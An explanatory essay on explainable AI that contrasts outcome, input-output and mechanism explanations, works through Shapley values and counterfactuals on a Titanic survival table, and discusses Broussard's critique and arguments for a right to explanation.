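# Explainable AI: who an explanation is for and what question it answers

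## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The name is fairly recent. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The aim goes back at least to the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN included a component for explaining its advice. MYCIN could show the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them by hand. Most systems that now score borrowers or read medical scans don't use hand-written rules, and it is much less clear what an explanation of them should contain. Someone whose loan application fails may want to know what led to the refusal. The bank's data team may want to know which entries on the form changed the score, and a researcher may want to know what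 calculations the model performed internally. All of them will ask for an "explanation", and most disputes in the field are about which of these accounts deserves the name and who decides.

### From features to a decision

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in features, such as a person's age or income, and outputs a prediction. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit scoring company FICO builds its models from features such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. During training, an algorithm rather than a person sets the weights, adjusting them until the predictions fit the known repayment histories of many past borrowers as closely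 as possible. The lender can then enter a new applicant's features to get a prediction.

The only goal of this kind of training is to fit the records. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label everything orange a basketball and still do very well on further pictures from the same collection. Being orange correlates with being a basketball in these pictures, but it is not what makes something a basketball. Similarly, a model can predict fairly well who survived the Titanic without any information about who got into a lifeboat.

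A model's prediction leads to a decision only once a person or a rule determines how to act on it. If a model gives an applicant a 12 per cent chance of defaulting, somebody still has to decide what chance is too high, and that choice is not in the model's weights. Spam filters use a simple rule, discarding any message whose predicted chance of being spam passes a threshold. In other cases a person makes the choice, and two people can choose differently given the same output. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a reader who takes a rain forecast to mean "essentially no chance of rain" and goes to the beach. Another reader, trained in meteorology, looks at the coefficients of the same model, recognises an approaching cold front and makes other plans.

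In commercial systems, a decision can depend on much more than a model's prediction. Martens and colleagues point out that these systems may combine several models with business rules, guard rails, blacklists and whitelists. If a bank turned someone down because of a blacklist, or because it had lowered its threshold the month before, even a perfect account of the model would not explain the refusal. The available methods usually explain the prediction, though people often describe this as "explaining the decision".

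### Why a neural network counts as a black box

In an early essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), Lipton described the popular view that simple statistical models are interpretable while neural networks are black boxes, meaning that people can observe what goes in and what comes out but cannot reason about what happens in between. The term "black box" is a little misleading because it suggests that the contents are hidden. Some companies do keep their models secret, but that is a separate problem. The developers of a large neural network can look up every number in it and still not know why it produced a given output.

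Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, explained how a chatbot computes its replies in a podcast interview, Frazier, Batson and Patja's *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (2025). A neural network consists of many small units called artificial neurons. When someone types a message to a chatbot, the program turns each word into a list of numbers. Each neuron takes in some of these numbers, does some multiplication and addition, applies a threshold, and passes a new number on to further neurons. The final output is a list of scores for how likely each possible word is to come next. The chatbot produces a high-scoring word, then repeats the calculation for the next one. All the numbers are stored on chips in a data centre, and no single step is mysterious.

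A neural network's decisions are hard to explain because its numbers were learned in training. Batson contrasts this with ordinary software, where an engineer wrote every line and anyone who wants to know why the program did something can step through the code and find the line responsible. A network has no such lines, so one can say exactly what a given neuron multiplied and added without knowing what this had to do with loans, tumours or the next word of a poem.

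Lipton's 2016 paper calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. A person could easily do this for a credit model with four weights, but not for a network with billions of them. The result depends on the model's size rather than its type, so a linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For this reason, Lipton denies that any of these families is interpretable by nature.

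People can misunderstand a weight even when it is easy to read. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its features also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Presumably this is because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. Someone who saw only the positive weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

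Researchers now disagree about how opaque neural networks still are. Anthropic's interpretability team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and states on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata from the company Goodfire, proposes the much more hopeful working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Preliminary audits of one such model, Qwen3-32B, estimate that roughly 2 to 4 per cent of its neurons are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

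This is a striking change if it holds up. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it carries over to their unpublished designs. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also not enough to explain how they combined to produce a particular answer. Meanwhile, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term programme of fully understanding the mechanisms and towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months.

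### Three things to explain

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, and the bank refuses the loan. An outcome explanation describes the real-world events that led to the refusal: she lost her job in the spring and fell behind on two bills, just as the bank was tightening its lending. An input-output explanation describes how the model's output depended on its inputs. In this case, the two late payments raised her predicted risk above the bank's limit. A mechanism explanation traces the internal computation that turned those late payments and the rest of her application into the predicted risk.

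All of these are causal accounts, but the applicant and the researcher want the causes of different things. Martens and colleagues observe that even data scientists with experience of causal inference have trouble separating causes in the model from causes in the world. They write that "Why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model with accurate proxies can predict who will default without representing what makes people default. A postcode, for example, might change the score substantially without ever having caused anyone to miss a payment.

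A full explanation of the refusal has to include the model, because the model's output is one of the events that led to the refusal. But an explanation of the model doesn't have to cover the other events. An analyst could know exactly how the score depends on late payments without knowing why this applicant paid late.

Much of the technical work in XAI is on input-output explanations, and two forms are especially common. A feature attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to one output, for instance how much late payments raised an applicant's predicted risk and how much a steady job lowered it. A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another output; in one example from Martens and colleagues, the system would have accepted the applicant with an extra $200 of income. Both differ from an answer to a contrastive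 question, which has the form "why this rather than that?", such as why the bank refused the loan rather than offering a smaller one.

Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one complicated piece of software is another. Using a separate algorithm also raises the problem of faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches what the model computed.

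Whoever explains a model's decision can choose among accurate explanations. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately withholds another counterfactual, that the system would have approved her if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model. It is hard to believe that they are equally good explanations, but the definition of a counterfactual explanation does not distinguish between them.

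### A vocabulary without agreed meanings

The field's own terms don't settle what it means to explain a decision. In 2016 Lipton noticed that papers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. A survey of the literature suggested that there was no agreed definition, and Lipton concluded that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Some researchers meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Others meant post hoc explanations, which may convey something useful without revealing how the model works. A decision-maker can be interpretable in the second sense without being transparent. A loan officer, for example, can give reasons for a decision even though nobody can trace what her brain did to reach it.

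Batson makes a similar distinction, using the example of Serena Williams missing a tennis shot. A commentator might blame distraction, an injury the week before or a bad workout the previous day. A physical account would describe where she stepped, how her knee moved, how low she swung, and which muscle fibres contracted too slowly for lack of fuel because she had not eaten. Batson calls the commentator's version an explanation and the physical version an interpretation. In this usage, explainability requires an account that makes sense to the listener, even if it is not causally correct, while interpretability requires one that gets the mechanism right.

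The tennis example conflates two differences between the accounts, their level of detail and whether they are true. If Williams was carrying an injury, the commentator has named a real cause of the miss, only a more distant one. Batson's physical account itself ends with a skipped meal, which a commentator might mention. Tennis is also simpler than lending because both accounts concern the same missed shot, whereas the refused applicant and the engineer may be trying to explain different events.

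Others use the same two words the opposite way round. What Batson calls interpretability is roughly what NIST, the US standards agency, calls explainability. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, *AI RMF 1.0*, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of what the system is for. Broniatowski, in an earlier report for the agency, illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

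Broniatowski also collects rival definitions from computer science. Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models constrained in form so that people can use them or so that they are consistent with what is known about the subject, and "explainable" for cases where a second model accounts for a black box. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present" something in terms a human understands, which uses one of the disputed words to define the other. In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledged in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency", and adopted "explainability" as an umbrella term.

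Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, think that using "explanation" in different senses does real damage. They call it a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which different people pack different meanings. Researchers build something that meets a technical definition, call it an explanation, and so seem to have supplied what the public was asking for. In the paper's example, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules produced the choice and who must pay for the wall. A correct answer to any one of them may be useless to the others.

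Gilpin and colleagues would therefore judge an explanation by its purpose, its audience's knowledge and the information available from the system. This seems sensible, but an explanation must do more than satisfy its audience. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation, so a bank could satisfy someone it refused a loan with a sentence that said nothing. Technical correctness alone is not enough either, because the bank could meet that standard by handing the applicant a file of several billion numbers. Somebody has to decide what counts as enough, and the applicant, the researcher who studies the model and the court that hears the complaint have different reasons for wanting to make that decision.

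## The Titanic lifeboats: a worked example

The Titanic disaster is useful for comparing explanations because both the events and the models are well documented. Two official inquiries in 1912 investigated who survived and how, and the passenger list later became one of the most familiar practice datasets in machine learning. A simple model of the data fits in a small table, so anyone can check by hand how the model reached its output and then see how much of what happened it leaves out.

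### Who got into the boats

The Titanic hit an iceberg at 11.40 pm on 14 April 1912 and sank at about 2.20 the next morning. It carried 20 boats with room for 1,178 people, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived*. The inquiry's tables list 2,201 people on board, of whom 711 survived (32.3 per cent) and 1,490 died. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Information on the Titanic* instead gives 2,228 aboard and 705 saved, and IFLScience's *How many people survived the Titanic* cites the US Senate inquiry's figure of about 1,517 dead. The calculations below all use the British numbers, and the differences are too small to matter for them.

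People usually explain the Titanic's death toll by the shortage of lifeboats. *The Titanic Disaster*, a chapter that teaches data analysis, gives this explanation in its first lines. It is correct but incomplete. Even if every boat had been full, 1,023 people would have had no place, but the boats could also have held 467 more people than survived. Boat 1, a small emergency boat, left with 12 people and had room for 40. Boat 7 left with 27 and boat 6 with 28, and each had room for 65.

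The British inquiry heard many reasons why lifeboats left with empty seats. Early in the night the ship seemed safer than a small boat hanging 65 feet above the water, and some women refused to get in or would not leave their husbands. Some officers feared that a full boat would buckle on the way down. The captain apparently meant to take on more people through doors lower in the hull, but nobody opened them. News that another ship, the Carpathia, was coming may have made passengers less willing to leave. The inquiry concluded that better organisation might have saved more people, and that if no more women would come, the crew should have filled the boats with men.

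The order to load women and children came at about 12.30. The blog Simanaitis Says (2013) describes a port-side officer who took it to mean women and children only, while his counterpart on the starboard side let men in if no women or children were waiting. Witnesses at the British inquiry counted 36 male passengers in the starboard boats and 7 in the port boats. The inquiry called these counts "quite unreliable", with good reason. They add up to 43 men, but 129 male passengers survived, and only about 60 people joined the boats later from the water and the two makeshift rafts, too few to account for the difference. Still, the higher starboard count fits the blog's account, and a man's chances probably depended in part on which side of the deck he was standing.

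Survival among adult women fell sharply from first class to third, with 140 of 144 surviving in first class, 80 of 93 in second and 76 of 165 in third. Among adult men, survival was lowest in second class, where 14 of 168 lived, compared with 57 of 175 in first and 75 of 462 in third. All 24 children in second class survived, as did 27 of the 79 in third.

### How the passenger list became a teaching dataset

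Most people who train models on Titanic data use a list of individual passengers rather than the inquiry's totals. *About the titanic dataset* traces the list mainly to Encyclopedia Titanica, a website about the people on board, and to Eaton and Haas's 1994 book *Titanic: Triumph and Tragedy*. The list covers 1,309 passengers and leaves out the crew. *Feature Engineering with the Titanic dataset*, part of a university course, uses the well-known extract of 891 passengers, with columns for name, sex, age, class, ticket, fare, cabin, port of embarkation and number of relatives aboard.

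Teachers like this file because it is small, the outcome is a plain yes or no, and the columns mix numbers with categories. It also has gaps, as real data usually do: the age is missing for 177 of the 891 passengers and the cabin for 687. Students already know the story, so they can tell whether a result makes sense. The file's popularity now leads more people to use it. For example, the tutorial for RuleXAI, a program for explaining models, says it uses the Titanic because so many other examples do.

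The file doesn't record when a passenger woke up, which side of the deck he reached, which officer he met there or which lifeboat, if any, he boarded. A fuller version of the passenger list does include boat numbers, but modellers normally remove that column before training because it almost reveals who survived. This is sensible for practising prediction, but it removes the best record of how passengers survived.

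### One passenger, worked by hand

The example is a man who travelled in third class and died. The model is only a table of survival rates by sex and class, calculated from the British inquiry's figures with children included. "Training" it means counting, and making a prediction means looking up the right cell.

| | Male | Female | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 62 of 180 (34.4%) | 141 of 145 (97.2%) | 203 of 325 (62.5%) |
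| Second class | 25 of 179 (14.0%) | 93 of 106 (87.7%) | 118 of 285 (41.4%) |
| Third class | 88 of 510 (17.3%) | 90 of 196 (45.9%) | 178 of 706 (25.2%) |
| Crew | 192 of 862 (22.3%) | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 212 of 885 (24.0%) |
| Everyone | 367 of 1,731 (21.2%) | 344 of 470 (73.2%) | 711 of 2,201 (32.3%) |

The model gives him a 17.3 per cent chance of survival, 15 points below the average of 32.3 per cent for everyone on board. A feature attribution divides those 15 points between his sex and his class. One way is to start from the average, reveal the features one at a time and measure how far each moves the prediction. Learning that he is male lowers it to 21.2 per cent, a drop of 11.1 points, and learning that he is in third class lowers it by another 3.9. Revealing his class first gives drops of 7.1 points for class and 8.0 for sex.

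The order changes the answer because class matters less once one knows that he is a man. Among women, being in third class brings the rate down from 73.2 to 45.9 per cent, but among men only from 21.2 to 17.3. Neither order is obviously the right one. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort, takes the average over all of them. Write v for the prediction when only the features in brackets are known. With two features there are two orders, and the formulas are:

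φ(sex) = ½ [v(sex) − v(none)] + ½ [v(sex, class) − v(class)]

φ(class) = ½ [v(class) − v(none)] + ½ [v(sex, class) − v(sex)]

Putting in the unrounded rates gives:

φ(sex) = ½ (−11.10) + ½ (−7.96) = −9.5 points

φ(class) = ½ (−7.09) + ½ (−3.95) = −5.5 points

The two values add up to the 15-point gap between the prediction for him and the average, as Shapley values always do. His sex accounts for somewhat less than two-thirds of the gap, and his class for the rest.

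These numbers depend on the average he is compared with. If the crew are excluded, the overall survival rate is 37.9 per cent and the rate for males is 20.1. The same calculation then gives −12.9 points for sex and −7.8 for class, although his prediction has not changed. Different ways of computing Shapley values can also disagree, for reasons that don't arise in a table this simple.

The attribution of −5.5 compares him with a mixture of everybody on board, many of them women, and not with the same man on a more expensive ticket. It therefore doesn't mean that he would have been safer in a better class. The model gives a man in second class a 14.0 per cent chance of survival, which is lower than his own. The raw passenger data have the same pattern. *Multiplicative Effect Modeling* (Yin, Richardson and Wang, 2019) found that among men aged 25 to 57, 62.8 per cent died in first class, 93.0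 per cent in second and 82.9 per cent in third.

A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by describing a definite change. Suppose the model predicts survival when the rate is above 50 per cent. Moving him to first class would raise his prediction only to 34.4 per cent, and no other change that keeps him male would raise it above 50 either. Making him a woman in third class would raise it to 45.9 per cent. The nearest change that would put him in a group of passengers above 50 per cent is to make him a woman in second class, at 87.7 per cent.

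This is true of the model, but he could not have used it that night, and it is little help to anyone who wants to know why he died. The British inquiry's remark that the crew should have filled the empty places with men is also a counterfactual, but it is about the boats rather than his entry in a table, and the operators of later ships could act on it.

Opacity can't be the problem either, because the model's whole mechanism is to find the cell for third-class males and divide 88 by 510. That easily meets Lipton's test of a simulatable model. We can completely explain both the model's input-output behavior and its mechanism without mentioning the lifeboats.

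### Broussard's Titanic

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, made a similar argument in her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence*. She trained a model on the passenger data, then used the history of the sinking to show what the model left out. The World Economic Forum's *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI* reports that the model predicted survival with 97 per cent accuracy and that its most important feature was the fare. The article doesn't say whether Broussard measured the accuracy on passengers the model had already seen. This matters because a model with enough branches can get nearly all of its training examples right by memorising them.

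Broussard thought the real reason was that first-class passengers could reach the lifeboats first. Sourcegraph's *Strange Loop 2019*, a write-up of a talk she gave at a programming conference, names class rather than fare as the most important feature. It explains the class difference by claiming that second- and third-class passengers were behind locked gates until those in first class had reached the lifeboats. ALCTS's *Meredith Broussard on Artificial Unintelligence* gives a milder version, in which first-class passengers simply had access to the boats first.

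The stronger version is hard to reconcile with the official finding. The British inquiry investigated whether the crew had kept third-class passengers away from the boat deck or given others precedence there, and concluded that they "were not unfairly treated." It attributed their higher death rate to their greater reluctance to leave the ship, their unwillingness to part with their baggage, and the difficulty of bringing them up from quarters at the extreme ends of the ship. Even the lawyer for some of the dead passengers' relatives told the court he had no evidence that anyone had tried to hold third-class passengers back.

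*The "Titanic" and after*, a fiercely partisan editorial from the World Socialist Movement, quotes the finding with contempt and cites a first-class passenger who said that his own class had preference in getting into the boats. A better reason to doubt the finding is that the inquiry called no third-class passengers as witnesses. One of them, Daniel Buckley, told the separate US Senate inquiry that a crewman had locked a gate in front of steerage passengers, who then broke through it. Later historians generally accept that there were barriers between the classes but disagree about how far the crew used them to hold people back. On this evidence, a locked gate probably delayed some people. The evidence does not support the much broader claim that gates held back everyone in second and third class, which also fits badly with the survival of 80 of the 93 women in second class.

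Broussard's main point doesn't depend on the gates. Suppose one historian blames locked gates, another the long route up from the lower decks, and a third the passengers' own reluctance to leave. *Datasets and models*, a chapter in a textbook on explaining models, suggests that cabins in the better classes may have been closer to the deck. Each of these explanations leads to the same low survival rate in third class. A model trained on the passenger list would have the same predictions and Shapley values whichever was true, so we would need witness accounts and deck plans, rather than further study of the model, to choose between them.

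Broussard also tells the story of two friends from first class, Jack and Milton. In Sourcegraph's write-up, both helped to load the boats and stayed behind until their only chance was to jump. Milton went first, dropped straight down the side of the ship and died. Jack jumped as far out as he could and lived. The write-up calls this the only real difference between them and says that nobody could capture it in data.

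This seems too strong in two ways. Somebody could have added a column for how each person left the ship, and it might well have been useful if hundreds of people had jumped in front of witnesses. It is also difficult to know from only two men whether the jump decided who survived. One may have been a better swimmer, or come up nearer to something that floated. Still, the jump is a good example of an outcome explanation, because it is something one man did and the other did not, at the point where their fates diverged. Sex and class cannot explain the difference, since the two men shared both.

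It is unclear who first used the lifeboats as an example in this debate. Broussard's book is an early published use of the Titanic to show what a model leaves out. The book also seems to discuss how the officers interpreted their orders. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) had Google's NotebookLM summarise the book chapter by chapter, and the summary of the Titanic chapter lists the officers' interpretation of their orders among the things missing from the dataset. That wording is NotebookLM's rather than Broussard's, and she found that it made mistakes about other chapters.

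### Different models, different reasons

Broussard's model ranked fare first, but not every analysis of the Titanic data does. Rousseeuw (2025) fitted a logistic regression to the 1,309 passengers in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* and found that sex mattered most, followed by class and then age. Huang cites earlier work by Kakde and colleagues in *The Prediction and Feature Importance Investigation in Titanic Survival Prediction* that found age had a high influence. The hand calculation above also puts sex ahead of class, at least for a man in third class.

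These results are compatible because they are about different models. Rousseeuw left fare out of his model, so anything it might have contributed was either credited to class or lost. Fare takes many values, so a model that includes it has many places to split the passengers into small groups, whereas sex offers only one. Some common importance scores favour features with many possible splits. The scores also measure different things. Rousseeuw's measures how much each feature's contribution varies from passenger to passenger. Once the model has been fitted, his method doesn't use the record of who survived, so it could rank the features even if the model were wrong about every passenger.

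The models also give different predictions for the same person. *Datasets and models* invents an eight-year-old boy called Johnny D, travelling alone in first class on a £72 ticket. Four models trained on the same data put his chance of survival at 77, 42, 66 and 22 per cent. When the chapter repeats the exercise with other software, the same four types of model give 64, 37, 84 and 22 per cent. The chapter reasonably suggests investigating why the predictions differ, to help decide which to trust, but the reasons will be about how each type of model handles a rare combination of features. The British inquiry's table lists five boys in first class, all of whom survived.

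So "sex was the most important factor" can mean that a model relied on it heavily, or that the officers' use of it decided who lived. Both are largely true of the Titanic, and a reader could easily take the first as evidence for the second. It is some evidence, but the model's ranking alone would not justify the conclusion. Researchers know from testimony that sex predicts survival so well because officers considered it when loading the boats.

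### If a model had allocated the seats

The models of the real disaster were built decades later, so they could not have affected who died. The following invented example shows how the case changes if a model takes part in the decision.

A hypothetical second ship carries the same people and has the same 1,178 lifeboat places, but this time every boat leaves full. Its owners have turned the Titanic's records into the table above and installed a system that assigns seats in order of predicted chance of survival, highest first. The 470 women and girls come first, from first class down to third, followed by the 180 men and boys in first class. The remaining 528 places go to some of the 862 male crew members, whose predicted rate is 22.3 per cent. The man in third class, whose predicted rate is 17.3 per cent, gets no seat and drowns.

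Now the model's output is one of the causes of his death, just as it was one of the causes of the refused loan. His score was too low because of his sex and class, so the input-output explanation is now part of the outcome explanation. The counterfactuals also change, because he would have had a seat if the ship's records had listed him in first class.

If a clerk mistakenly changes a dead man's class in the Titanic dataset today, the model's prediction for him changes, but he still died. On the second ship, the same error made before the sinking would have saved his life. A fairly good test of whether an explanation of a model also explains what happened to a person is whether changing the model's input at the time would have changed the person's outcome, and not only the model's output.

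As with the bank's limit, somebody had to decide how to use the predictions, and the owners chose to rank people from the highest score down. If they had thought that the people with the worst prospects needed a boat most, they could have used the same table from the bottom up. The 179 men and boys in second class would then have boarded first, followed by the 510 in third class, and the last 489 places would have gone to male crew. The model and its prediction for him would have been the same, but he would have lived, and every woman on board would have been left behind.

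The system would also appear very accurate, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would find very little wrong. It predicts that men in third class will probably die, and then keeps them out of the boats. If the owners retrained it on the results of the second sinking, the survival rate for third-class men in the training data would fall close to zero, and the next version would predict their deaths with even higher confidence.

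### Five people with different questions

The widow of the man in third class would want to know why he died when the boats had empty seats. On the real ship, he might have slept through the first hour, or reached the port side, where an officer was turning men away. An attribution score would not help her find that out. On the second ship, she would also need to know about the model, and she would probably ask who had thought it acceptable to assign seats that way.

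The modeller wants to know why the table, or a more complicated model that replaces it, predicts 17.3 per cent, whether the prediction would change if the fare were included, and why another model gives a different number. Shapley values are a reasonable answer to some of these questions. She can do her job well without knowing what an officer shouted on the port side.

Broussard, quoted by the World Economic Forum, makes the moral point that an insurer could use the model to justify cheaper travel insurance for first-class passengers, which would penalise people for not being rich. Even an insurer who only wants a good prediction has a practical reason to care about the lifeboats, because his next customer will sail on a different ship. International rules have since required large passenger ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone, as 99% Invisible's *The Titanic's Best Lifeboat* notes.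 On such a ship, the connection between class and survival may be weaker or may not exist, depending on what caused it.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry worked through 26 questions from the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping. Its *Findings of the Court* shows that the list began with who was on board, by sex and class. The court wanted much the same facts that a modeller would put into a table, but it used them to judge conduct and change the rules. The last question concerned the Board itself. The inquiry's *Board of Trade's Administration* reports that critics charged the Board with failing to keep its regulations on life-saving equipment up to date. For the second ship, a court would have to examine the seating system and the people who approved it.

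A shipbuilder would ask why a safety plan that had worked in other sinkings failed on the Titanic. 99% Invisible describes how designers of the period thought of the ship as its own best lifeboat. It was supposed to stay afloat after a collision, or at least sink slowly enough for help to arrive. The boats would ferry people to another vessel in several trips, so they didn't need to hold every passenger at once. The Titanic could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg let water into a fifth. The radio operator on the nearby Californian had gone to bed shortly before the distress call. The sex and class of the man in third class are irrelevant to the shipbuilder's question.

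## The view that explanations are owed to the people affected

One view is that explanations are owed to the people a decision affects. A modeller who cannot explain a score has a technical problem to solve, but an applicant who cannot find out why a bank refused her doesn't know whether to correct a mistake, save for another year or complain. If explanations matter mainly because of what she can do with them, her needs should determine what they contain, and an explanation that only a specialist can use does not give her what she is owed.

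### A right to know the rules

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) that people need explanations to protect their interest in "informed self-advocacy", which roughly means being able to stand up for themselves within an institution. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. A real example comes from Washington, D.C., which began using a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

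Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on decision-makers' discretion. To count as a right, such a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept. She addresses these conditions in order.

People's interest in self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, being able to plan their lives to meet them, and being able to challenge decisions that apply them wrongly or unfairly. Planning depends on being able to correct errors, because it makes little sense to spend years earning a qualification if an employer may overlook it and nobody will correct the mistake. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including courts, welfare offices,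 and private firms that distribute something as important as credit. Such an institution can legitimately punish people only if they had the chance to obey its rules, and competition for scarce benefits is fair only if everyone can find out what the rules require.

The imaginary second ship, which gives lifeboat seats to the people with the best predicted chance of survival, is a good test of this. Passengers who knew the rule before sailing could object to it or travel with another line, but a man in third class who learned it as the ship sank could do neither.

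Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfair treatment, even though evidence alone would be easier to provide. One example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer was using it to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. To see the problem, she needs to know why the employer used the score.

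Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can argue about whether the rule is good or whether someone has misapplied it. A causal explanation gives the rule and general facts about how people can meet it. In lending, these would be facts about what makes borrowers repay, not how a model produced one applicant's score.

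The condition about cost is the hardest to meet. A detailed explanation may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert, but tailoring a simple one to each person would force institutions to collect a lot of data and document every decision in detail. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and pay for experts to help people use them for free. After Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

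An Australian case suggests that general descriptions can be enough. To find overpaid benefits, the government used an algorithm that spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or none, and many received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct the mistakes without knowing more about how the system handled their own files.

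This strongly supports telling people the rules, but the Australian rule was a single line of arithmetic. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that fit a simpler model with explicit rules to the network's outputs. She accepts that some of these rules will be rather inaccurate. She would prohibit an opaque procedure when people have no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules and its decisions either do serious harm or withhold something people are entitled to. Many institutions would find this standard very demanding.

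A decision can also be worth explaining to someone who can do nothing about it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call this the inherent value of explanation and connect it with dignity. They cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may accept an unfavourable result more readily if they think the procedure treated them with respect. The Titanic widow still seems to be owed an explanation, even though she has no decision to appeal or application to resubmit. Selbst and Barocas agree that this value is real but find it hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness. It also gives little guidance about what the explanation should contain.

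### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had earlier proposed a kind of explanation that is much easier to automate. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand why she received a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for her to get a better result in future. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her it would have offered one if she had earned £45,000.

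A counterfactual explanation describes what a model's output depends on, and it can be accurate even if the model is wrong about the world. This idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose Sam trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, and would not trust her otherwise. Her star sign explains why he trusts her, although it has nothing to do with whether she is trustworthy.

To find one, a computer searches for the input closest to the person's own that would give the desired output. Wachter and colleagues write the search as:

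arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant's list of features, and x′ is an altered list that the computer tries. The trained model is f, so f(x′) is its output for the altered list, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term measures how far the output for the altered list is from that target, and d measures how much the altered list differs from the original. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target. "Arg min" selects the x′ that makes the total as small as possible, and taking the maximum over λ makes the penalty for any miss too large to accept. Unlike training, this search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the data.

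The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features, with k standing for each one. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely a feature varies. It is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value in the data. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale. Adding absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

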